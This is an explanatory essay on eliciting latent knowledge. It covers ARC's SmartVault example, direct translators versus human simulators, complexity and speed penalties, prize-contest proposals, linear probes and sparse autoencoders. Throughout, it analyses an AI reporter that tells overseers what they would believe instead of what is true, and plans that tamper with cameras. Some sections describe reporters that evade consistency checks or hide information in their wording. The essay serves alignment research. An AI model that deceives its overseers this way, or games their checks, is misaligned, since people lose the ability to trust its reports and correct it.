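# Direct Translators, Human Simulators and Sparse Dictionaries: Does Label-Free Training Report What a Model Represents?

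## Two reporters that agree on every labelled example

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it represents about the world when its ordinary outputs leave that information out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a model that predicts camera footage accurately but can still leave the people who watch it badly misinformed. The report also describes two ways a system that answers questions about such a model could work: the direct translator and the human simulator. Researchers still use both terms; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, uses them to introduce a new training method.

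A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry the information available to later layers. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. Training adjusts the network to lower an error score, called the loss, and the network can end up with any internal code that lowers it.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe, the simplest tool for reading activations, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. An investigator collects inputs with known answers, such as statements marked true or false, and records the activations $a$ at one layer for each. She then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The network itself does not change. In the general form given by Belinkov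 (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, a model $f$ has a representation $f_l(x)$ of input $x$ at layer $l$, and a probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to some property $z$. Probes take little compute to train, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) still describes them as standard tools for language models.

In this literature, an ontology is the set of variables a model or a person uses to describe the world. A sailor describes the weather by wind and swell, while a forecasting program may describe it by the pressure in each cell of a grid. A probe has to translate from one ontology to another because its labels are in human terms and its inputs are not. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of its work, identifies this translation as the core difficulty.

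### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues describe the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system does it for them. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose video should rate well.

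The ratings depend only on the video, so an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show an old picture of the room, gets the same rating as one that stops the thief. Reading the plan does not help much, because many plans are too complicated for a person to follow. More cameras would help for a while, and ARC favours them, but it does not want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than the search finds ways round them.

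Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because if a thief has made the camera show a diamond, an accurate forecast of the footage depends on that interference. So ARC adds a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. To train it, people write answers for scenes they can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the actuators and any tampering is obvious. ARC hopes that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these scenes will also answer correctly where nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already modelled the scene and translating the result may be the most natural way to answer.

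### How each reporter fills in the human's variables

To see how the hope could fail, they suppose that the predictor works internally as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing into it. One variable might record whether the diamond is in the room and another the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the joint probability of all the rest, and uses it to get the distribution over the second part of the video.

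The labellers also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer probable values for their own variables, and answer each question using the relevant ones.

The direct translator starts from the predictor's finished inference and computes each human variable as a function of some of the predictor's variables. Suppose a person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every point $(x, y, z)$ in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to the option that covers that position.

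The human simulator discards nearly all of this, taking from the predictor only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part. It then runs the human's inference on these and gives the answer the human would have reached. Christiano and colleagues describe the translator as filling in what the human *should* believe, and the simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe after seeing that footage.

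Suppose a thief hangs a convincing screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond. The predictor's variables represent no diamond in the vault, so the translator answers that it is gone. The simulator answers that the diamond is safe, because the footage still shows it and a viewer would believe the footage. This scene is a disagreement case, meaning an input on which the truth, as the predictor represents it, differs from what a person would believe. If training produces the simulator, the search procedure again favours plans that fool the viewer.

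ARC grants that no real network does tidy inference in one big Bayes net. But it wants a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so it rejects a method if there is even one coherent case in which the method could fail. A reader who cares only about what will probably happen in practice can reasonably ask for more than a possible failure. Christiano and colleagues offer a little more. They expect realistic predictors to use something like this inference among many other strategies, and they see no reason why messier reasoning would make an honest reporter easier to train.

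### Why the labels cannot choose between them

Write $h(x)$ for what a person believes about scene $x$ after seeing the footage, and $t(x)$ for what the predictor represents. The translator outputs $t(x)$ and the simulator outputs $h(x)$. The label is also $h(x)$, since a person who saw the footage wrote it. Training scores a reporter $r$ by its average loss over $n$ labelled scenes:

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(r(x_i),\, h(x_i)\big)$$

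If people and the predictor both judge every labelled scene correctly, the two reporters give the same output on each one, $t(x_i) = h(x_i)$. They therefore have the same loss, whatever penalty $\ell$ the designer picks, and adding more scenes of this sort would not change that. The simulator's output equals the label by construction, so no set of labels from these viewers can give it a higher loss than the translator.

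The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration, and assume a predictor that is right about every scene.

| Scenes | Translator matches label | Simulator matches label | Translator matches truth | Simulator matches truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenes that people judge correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 tampered scenes, without labels | – | – | 10 | 0 |
| The same 1,000 scenes plus 5 that people mislabel | 1,000 of 1,005 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 1,000 of 1,005 |

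The two reporters agree on every scene in the first row. They disagree on all ten tampered scenes, but those scenes aren't used in training. Asking the same viewers to label them would make matters worse, because the viewers would write "still there" for all ten and the translator would be counted wrong each time.

The last row shows how a few labelling errors affect the loss. Suppose each reporter puts 99% probability on its answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. The loss is about 0.01 when the answer matches the label and about 4.6 when it doesn't. Over the original thousand scenes, both reporters average 0.010. With the five mislabelled scenes included, the simulator still averages 0.010, but the translator averages 0.033, more than three times as much, although 99.5% of the labels are right. A single mislabelled scene would also give the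 translator the higher loss, but by a smaller margin.

Christiano and colleagues read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who had earlier described much the same failure, as more worried about label errors than they are. They think errors are the more tractable half of the problem. A designer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. A second AI system could point out ways in which a labeller might be wrong. If a few labels have an outsized influence on the reporter, an algorithm may be able to find them for people to recheck. ARC also argues that any method that prefers the translator on perfect data would still prefer it with some small number of errors. That seems right, and it makes the tie in the table's first row the main problem.

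The argument shows only that the two reporters fit the labels equally well. ARC says it is not obvious which one training would find. Many other functions fit the labels too, including one that answers correctly until 2022 and then answers "banana" to every question, but ARC expects the ordinary pressure in training towards simpler functions to rule out such odd functions. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it is a coherent and fairly natural procedure. Christiano and colleagues went on to propose breaking the tie by penalising complex or slow reporters.

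### The same tie in language models

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains to a general audience how this problem arises for a chatbot. If every rewarded answer is both true and believed by the questioner, training does not favor a model that tells the truth over one that tells people what they already believe.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a version of this with linear probes as the reporters. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone. The right answer and the model's upcoming output match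 on those prompts but differ on Bob's, so a probe could learn to track either one, and its training data would not show which.

Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in ranking accuracy between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. This is decent evidence that, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, a probe can learn to report the right answer even when another reporter fits the training labels equally well. It applies to the human simulator only by analogy, though, because the alternative here was the model's own output under an error rule the researchers had trained into it, not a model of what some person would believe.

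*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed on negated statements. This led Marks and Tegmark to suggest that such probes pick up a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. That feature need not be human belief, but the logic is the same, because the training data contained no case in which the feature and truth disagreed.

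### Ontology identification

Translation looked easy in the diamond example because "inside the vault" is a simple function of positions in space. Ontology identification is the task of finding how the predictor's variables correspond to human concepts when the correspondence may not be simple. ARC uses the term for the case where the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main remaining task is to find that correspondence.

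One example in the 2021 report is precise enough to run as a program. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these counts by objects. One object has size 5, moves diagonally and corresponds to a particular pattern of cells. When asked how likely this object is to be at a given place and time, the translator looks up its pattern and adds the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. The simulator reduces the cells to counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them.

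Christiano and colleagues also describe looser mismatches. In one, which they consider a useful picture but an unlikely one, people think in terms of rigid bodies while the AI system's model contains only atoms and empty space. In another, a predictor forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without any variable for what an individual wants or believes. They worry most about what they call messy mismatches, where the predictor's variables are neither finer nor coarser than the human ones and may not look like abstractions to a human reader. They cite large language models, in which researchers recognise some of the internal computation but not a good deal of it.

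The right correspondence can be unclear. If people explain influenza by miasma and the predictor represents viruses, it is hard to say what an honest report about miasma would be. ARC therefore limits itself to questions with a plain answer, such as whether somebody has removed the diamond. Even for these questions, Christiano and colleagues say they do not know in general what the translating functions are or why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human's both correspond to reality, and that translation goes from one to the other through reality. They were also unsure how much solving ontology identification would achieve, and estimated that it makes up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

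### Labellers who know more

An obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows what really happened. A human operator could run the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then write the labels herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label then differs from the observer's belief, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong.

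This removes one bad reporter but not another, which does the best inference it can with human concepts, as though it simulated an observer patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses. This second reporter matches the operator's labels wherever the predictor has recognised the trick. It still fails when an attack relies on something that human concepts don't cover, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

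People could understand more of the world with the help of AI assistants that do science and explain the results honestly. ARC grants, for the sake of argument, that such assistants work. But training found the predictor's variables because they predict well, and there is no guarantee that assistants can explain them at a similar cost. The 2021 report draws a comparison with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train. ARC wants a method that adds little to the cost of the original system, so the labels leave out any understanding that would exceed that budget.

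The last proposal, which ARC calls imitative generalisation, drops explanation and searches directly for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict best. The best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well but would have no obvious way to label anything except the footage. Alternatively, the net might keep the old names but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

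Even then, ARC suggests, people could study the trained network directly, and the true correspondence might be obvious once they saw it. But they would still need some way to recognise it as true, which is the original problem. Sparse dictionaries are one way to start from the network instead, by searching for its own variables without labels.

### What it takes to say that a model knows

All of this assumes that the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They list features which, taken together, they regard as strong evidence that a model gave answer $A$ while knowing that a different answer $A'$ was better:

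- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, call it $Z$, both for this input and for the relevant training examples.
- $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers.
- $Z$ has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model can predict how people talk about $Z$, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people could judge $Z$ themselves and training rewarded it for doing so.
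- $Z$ matters to the task, in that the best output would have been different had $Z$ been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks $Z$ robustly, and the model achieves a lower loss because it does.
- On this particular input, that same feature earns the model a much lower loss than it would have had in a world where $A$ was the better answer.

The thief with the screen fits the list well. The question of whether the diamond is in the room is unambiguous, and the predictor forecasts the footage correctly because something in its computation tracks the theft and the screen. ARC does not claim that knowledge requires every item on the list, and it leaves hard cases to human judgement. This weakens the definition but has little effect on the argument so far, which relies only on clear cases.

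A probe's accuracy cannot show that a feature meets the requirement of lowering the model's loss. As Belinkov points out, the investigator trains the probe separately from the model, so a successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from the activations but does not show whether the model uses it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) describe a simulation in which they passed two hidden quantities through a fixed random mapping and a small network, then fitted a linear readout to recover them. The readout recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide, matching its performance on a network trained for the purpose.

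The researchers then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two quantities explain. The quantities explained about 20% of it in the untrained network and over 99% in one trained under a penalty on large weights. High accuracy on labelled examples, even with every label correct, is therefore not enough to meet ARC's standard for saying that a model knows something. The result does not show that truth probes fail to find anything the model represents, because two smooth quantities in a simulation are very different from the truth of a sentence in a language model.

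## Why preferring simple or fast reporters does not single out the translator

Engineers often add a penalty to the loss, called a regulariser, that depends on how a network computes its output and not just on whether the output is right. Christiano and colleagues tried to use such penalties to break the tie between the two reporters. Training then minimises

$$L(r) + \lambda\, C(r)$$

where $L(r)$ is the loss on the labelled scenes, $C(r)$ is some measurable cost of the reporter $r$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that cost counts. With error-free labels the two reporters tie on $L$, so whichever has the lower $C$ wins. ARC tried five costs and found a counterexample to each, though it thought some of the counterexamples were weak.

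### Complexity and computation time

The translator looks like the shorter program because it needs only a function for each human concept, while the simulator has to contain the whole human model. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues also suggest training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator then needs very few functions, but the simulator still needs the whole human model.

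The simulator's size depends only on the human model, which stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's size has no obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor tracks rigid bodies, the translator has to group bodies into people. If it tracks molecules, the translator must first assemble the bodies, and a predictor that works with atoms or fields adds further steps. At some point the translator needs a longer description than the human model. ARC admits that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but it thought translation might already be complex for the networks of 2021. A complexity penalty may therefore work for small predictors but fail above some size that nobody knows in advance.

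A penalty on computation time is more likely to favor the translator. The simulator must run inference through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator reads off results the predictor has already computed. A huge predictor still makes the translator slower, because with $10^{13}$ variables, almost any question might involve many of them. But reusing the predictor's inference may also save more work as predictors grow.

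Whether a preference for fast reporters favors the translator depends on how hard the human inference is. If exact inference in the human model took little computation, the simulator's running time would be fixed, and a large enough predictor would make the translator slower. Exact inference cannot always be easy, because a person who sees an encrypted message would have to break the cipher to infer what it says. But the labelled scenes may contain no such problems, and the translator might not be able to break a cipher either. The designer would need scenes where the inference is hard for the simulator, the predictor has already done it, and no faster shortcut exists. ARC could not rule out such a dataset and found this approach more hopeful than its earlier attempts.

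### Which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads

The predictor computes variables such as the diamond's position, which the translator needs, before it computes the finished video, which the simulator needs. ARC therefore considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation that goes into the activations it reads, which is similar to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring the earliest. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, or a reporter could recompute everything from the raw inputs.

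Suppose the thief's screen later rips. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator must wait until the predictor has also computed the rip, because a viewer who sees the rip will no longer think the diamond is safe.

A different robbery reverses the advantage. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it has enough information to determine what the viewer will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that the viewer will think so. The reporter can learn this shortcut in training if it ever saves computation on the labelled scenes. The counterexample depends on that condition,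 and ARC argues only that it could hold.

### Tests across predictors and across scenes

A translator built for one predictor is useless for most others. It might detect the diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which is meaningless in a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. ARC proposed a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. Roughly, a reporter works with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted video.

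A bad reporter can get around this by storing a description of the intended predictor. It simulates the human if the predictor matches the description and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor and needs little extra computation. Storing the description takes extra parameters, which a complexity penalty would count. But a very large predictor can still have a short description, like a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same few laws. The description then adds little to the reporter's size, while translation can still take a lot of computation.

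The fifth penalty compares answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes with nearly identical actions and footage both involve tampering, but a viewer could spot it in only one. The simulator reports tampering only in that scene, and a person who compares the two answers may become suspicious. If training picks the comparison scenes at random, a dishonest reporter may have to account for a very large number of them, and answering honestly could take less computation.

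ARC's counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent to the person checking. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such reporter always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that it would be simpler or faster than the translator. Its complexity and running time should depend mostly on the human model, as the simulator's do, but they say this argument has large gaps and that some consistency check may give the translator a real advantage.

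### Proposals from the prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 submissions, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, with $274,000 awarded. To win a prize, a proposal had to withstand the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve the problem.

When two scenes have identical footage but the diamond is safe in only one, the translator's answers differ and the simulator's do not. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a computer generates random-looking choices.

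Suppose a viewer of some footage would think there is a 10% chance that the diamond was stolen. The reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "stolen" if the number is below 0.1. Its answers change with the predictor's state, but it answers "stolen" about as often when the diamond is safe as when it is gone. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, so is this reporter.

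A more demanding version rewards a reporter when a second AI system can use its answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A system with limited computation would struggle to use randomly scrambled answers. But a dishonest reporter could still pass information through its choice of wording, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot judge. Entrants responded by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center had to assume, to defeat these versions, that a reporter can use little computation to encode information in its choice among the possible worlds that fit the footage. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded the entrants prizes.

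Another winning proposal would penalise a reporter whose answers differ greatly when the predictor's activations are close. Suppose a thief raises the fake screen in one second, then in half a second in the next robbery, then in a quarter, until the whole movement fits between two camera frames. The translator's answers hardly change from one robbery to the next, while the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" the first time the camera misses the movement. The proposal fails if the predictor represents the world as sentences, because adding the word "not" changes the activations slightly and the meaning completely.

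Entrants also proposed training a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next. Translation may be the simplest method for the first predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. ARC notes that this resembles a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers. The approach can fail when a predictor acquires a new way of predicting. For example, a predictor that tracked cells in the Game of Life might begin to track moving patterns too. The translator needs a new part to handle the new method, and adding a human simulator for that part alone may be a smaller change. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human viewer for the rest.

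### Counting the units of a sparse dictionary

Several entrants proposed penalising the number of activations a reporter uses, and the same penalty can be applied to a sparse dictionary. Suppose the reporter is a linear probe on the dictionary's units, with score $w_1u_1 + \dots + w_mu_m + b$, where $u_j$ is the activation of unit $j$. Let the penalty $C$ be the number of nonzero weights.

Suppose, using invented counts, that one unit tracks whether a person would believe the diamond is in the room, while fifty units together represent whether it really is. With error-free labels, the simulator's penalty is $\lambda$ and the translator's is $50\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ selects the simulator. If the counts are reversed, any positive $\lambda$ selects the translator, so the rule itself does not favour truth over belief.

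Both results assume that the model already represents truth and belief in a form that a weighted sum can read. ARC's simulator does not need this assumption because it runs the human inference itself. A weighted sum of units cannot do that, so it can imitate a viewer only if the model already represents what the viewer would believe. Representing those beliefs may not help a predictor trained only on footage of a vault, but it is more likely to help a language model trained to predict what people write. Restricting the reporter to a sparse linear readout could therefore rule out the simulator in some models, but it could also rule out the translator if a weighted sum cannot recover the truth.

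The result that favours the simulator also requires belief to take fewer units than truth. This could happen if one unit represents what a viewer would believe and another represents hidden tampering, so that a readout has to combine them to get the truth. The translator then uses two units and the simulator one. Since no labelled scene contains hidden tampering, the second unit adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. The result that favours the translator requires something like the reverse, where one unit represents the truth and the readout has to correct for what a viewer cannot see to get the viewer's belief. In either case, a one-unit difference is enough to determine which reporter is favoured.

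In the earlier example with five mislabelled scenes, the label errors also made a difference: the translator's average loss was about 0.023 higher than the simulator's. If truth occupies one unit and belief fifty, the translator's penalty is $49\lambda$ lower, so its loss plus penalty is lower than the simulator's only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.0005. If belief occupies one unit and truth fifty, the errors and the penalty both favour the simulator.

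The outcome also depends on how the designer counts the units a reporter uses. The fifty units might each represent the truth in one kind of scene, with only one active at a time. Counting non-zero weights would then give a total of fifty for the translator, but counting only the units active on each input would give one, the same as for a one-unit simulator.

ARC raises a related objection to preferring reporters that read fewer activations. If a reporter can read different activations on each input, it will sometimes need fewer to determine what the viewer will believe than to determine what is true. If it must read the same activations every time, those activations may not include what the translator needs. A predictor might keep a list of claims about the world and store each one wherever there is room, so that no small fixed set of activations holds the answer to a given question. A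 dictionary could help if it represents each claim with the same unit wherever the predictor stores it, but that is a further assumption about the dictionary.

### Whether the worst case is solvable

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it described ELK as unsolved in the worst case and said the failures might or might not come up in practice. By November 2022 ARC was pursuing a different approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first explain why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond when nobody has tampered with the scene, then test whether the same explanation holds for a new forecast. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation changes, because the light no longer comes from an undisturbed diamond. ARC thought there was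 a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Work on it is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models achieve low loss at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals concern finding and using explanations of how trained networks behave, so the figure does not estimate whether ELK has a worst-case solution. Neither post claims such a solution or a proof that none exists.

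## What the training loss of a sparse dictionary rewards

Unlike the reporters described so far, which learn from answers that people write, a sparse dictionary learns only from a network's activations. Whether it separates truth from human belief therefore depends on what its training loss rewards. That loss is based on a hypothesis about how networks store information.

### Superposition

A network would be easy to read if each neuron, meaning each single number in its list of activations, stood for one concept. In large language models this seems to be rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. If concept $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and has direction $W_i$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$

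A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can store far more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. These directions overlap slightly, so one active concept looks like faint activity in several others. This interference does little harm if only a few concepts are active at a time.

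Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. One network had to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually all present, it kept only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

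If superposition occurs in a language model, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. An investigator can then look for a set of directions that rebuilds many activations using only a few directions for each.

### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, carried out this search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes how strongly each unit fires:

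$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's direction and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions in the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than $x$ has dimensions. Training minimises the average, over a large number of activations, of

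$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|u\|_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, the sum of the unit activations, also called the L1 penalty. It is used in place of the number of active units, which is hard to minimise by small adjustments because it does not change smoothly. A larger $\lambda$ makes the dictionary use fewer units per input and reconstruct each input less accurately.

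Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty by making the directions longer and the units' activations smaller, without using fewer units. They also "tie" the weights, so that each unit uses the same direction to read the model's activation and to reconstruct it. Many later SAEs let these two directions differ.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity term. It keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs, sets the others to zero, and minimises the reconstruction error:

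$$u = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Designers often add a small extra term to the loss to stop units from becoming permanently inactive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called BatchTopK, in which the SAE keeps the $B \times K$ largest outputs across a batch of $B$ inputs. A complicated input can then use more than $K$ units and a simple one fewer.

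### What the designer chooses

Neither loss contains a label, a rating or anyone's belief about the input. Human judgement comes in earlier, when the designer chooses the data, layer, dictionary size and degree of sparsity. Each choice affects which concepts get a unit.

What an SAE learns depends heavily on its training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, tests whether SAEs can rebuild the "refusal direction", which earlier work had linked to a chat model's refusal of requests. SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild it from a few interpretable units. An SAE trained on chat data rebuilt it better, although both kinds used activations from the same small chat model.

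Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that, at around layer 18, Google's Gemma-2-2B moves information about a word's first letter from the word's own position to the position where the model will answer. An investigator who studies only the word's position in later layers could easily miss that information.

A larger dictionary can divide a concept more finely. A small dictionary may have one unit for punctuation, while a large one has separate units for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the units in the larger one represented new concepts.

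The right sparsity is hard to guess. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a simulation with 128 known concepts in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$. Nobody knows the true number of concepts in a language model, so $K$ can't be tuned there by measuring the share recovered. The survey treats whether an SAE recovers a particular structure as a separate question from how well it does on its loss.

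### Truth and belief as two directions

As an invented example, suppose the vault's predictor represents "the diamond is present" with a direction $a$ and "a person would think it is present" with a direction $c$, where $a$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length one. In a normal scene the activation is $a + c$. In a tampered scene, where the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it, the activation is $c$.

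We can compare two dictionaries that each have a unit for $c$. The first also has a unit for $a$, while the second has a merged unit with direction $(a + c)/\sqrt{2}$, where the division keeps its length at one.

| | Dictionary $\{a,\ c\}$ | Dictionary $\{(a+c)/\sqrt{2},\ c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scene, $a + c$ | Both units fire at 1 | Merged unit fires at $\sqrt{2}$ |
| L1 cost of a normal scene | 2 | about 1.41 |
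| Tampered scene, $c$ | Unit $c$ fires at 1 | Unit $c$ fires at 1 |
| L1 cost of a tampered scene | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every scene exactly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. If 1% of scenes are tampered, the average L1 penalty is 1.99 for the dictionary with separate units and 1.41 for the one with the merged unit. The merged dictionary also uses only one active unit per scene.

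Reconstruction error also favors the merged unit in a TopK SAE with $K = 1$. With separate units, the SAE can reconstruct only half of a normal scene, while the merged unit reconstructs all of it. With $K = 2$ the two dictionaries tie, but in a real SAE hundreds of other concepts compete for the $K$ places. Using one merged unit instead of two separate ones frees a place for another concept, which lowers the error elsewhere.

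The merged dictionary requires encoder weights that are separate from its decoder weights. The merged unit can then compute $\sqrt{2}\,a$, and the unit for $c$ can compute $c - a$, which is zero on a normal scene and one on a tampered scene. With tied weights, the unit for $c$ would fire equally on both.

So the unit whose direction means "a person would think the diamond is present" fires only when a person is deceived. It is inactive in every normal scene, even though a person would think the diamond is present in all of them. The merged unit fires exactly when the diamond is there. Neither unit tracks belief any more, but this is still a decent result for someone who wants to catch tampering, provided she can work out what the units mean. The labels would come from a separate step after training, which the loss does not affect.

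The example leaves out scenes where the diamond is present but the viewer thinks it is gone. If the data included such scenes and the dictionary had room for a third unit, giving each kind of scene its own unit would again be the sparsest solution. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, in which a dictionary has a unit for "red triangle" instead of the separate "red" and "triangle" units one might want. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the composite unit can give the same reconstruction error with fewer active units.

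### When the training data contain no tampered scenes

Without the tampered scenes in the training data, every activation is $a + c$, the merged unit rebuilds all of them, and a unit for $c$ would never fire. Suppose the trained dictionary has only the merged unit, with tied weights and no offset.

On a tampered scene the merged unit fires at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which is half its normal strength. The SAE therefore reconstructs the scene as $(a + c)/2$, which is the activation of a normal scene at half strength. The reconstruction error is $(c - a)/2$, whose squared length is one half, compared with one for the original activation. No other firing strength would do better, because the squared error at strength $s$ is $1 - \sqrt{2}\,s + s^2$, which is never less than one half.

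An investigator who reads only the units sees a weaker "diamond present". The nonzero reconstruction error is a sign of the tampering, since the error was zero on every training scene. But real SAEs leave some error on nearly every input, and she could not learn from its size alone what the dictionary had missed.

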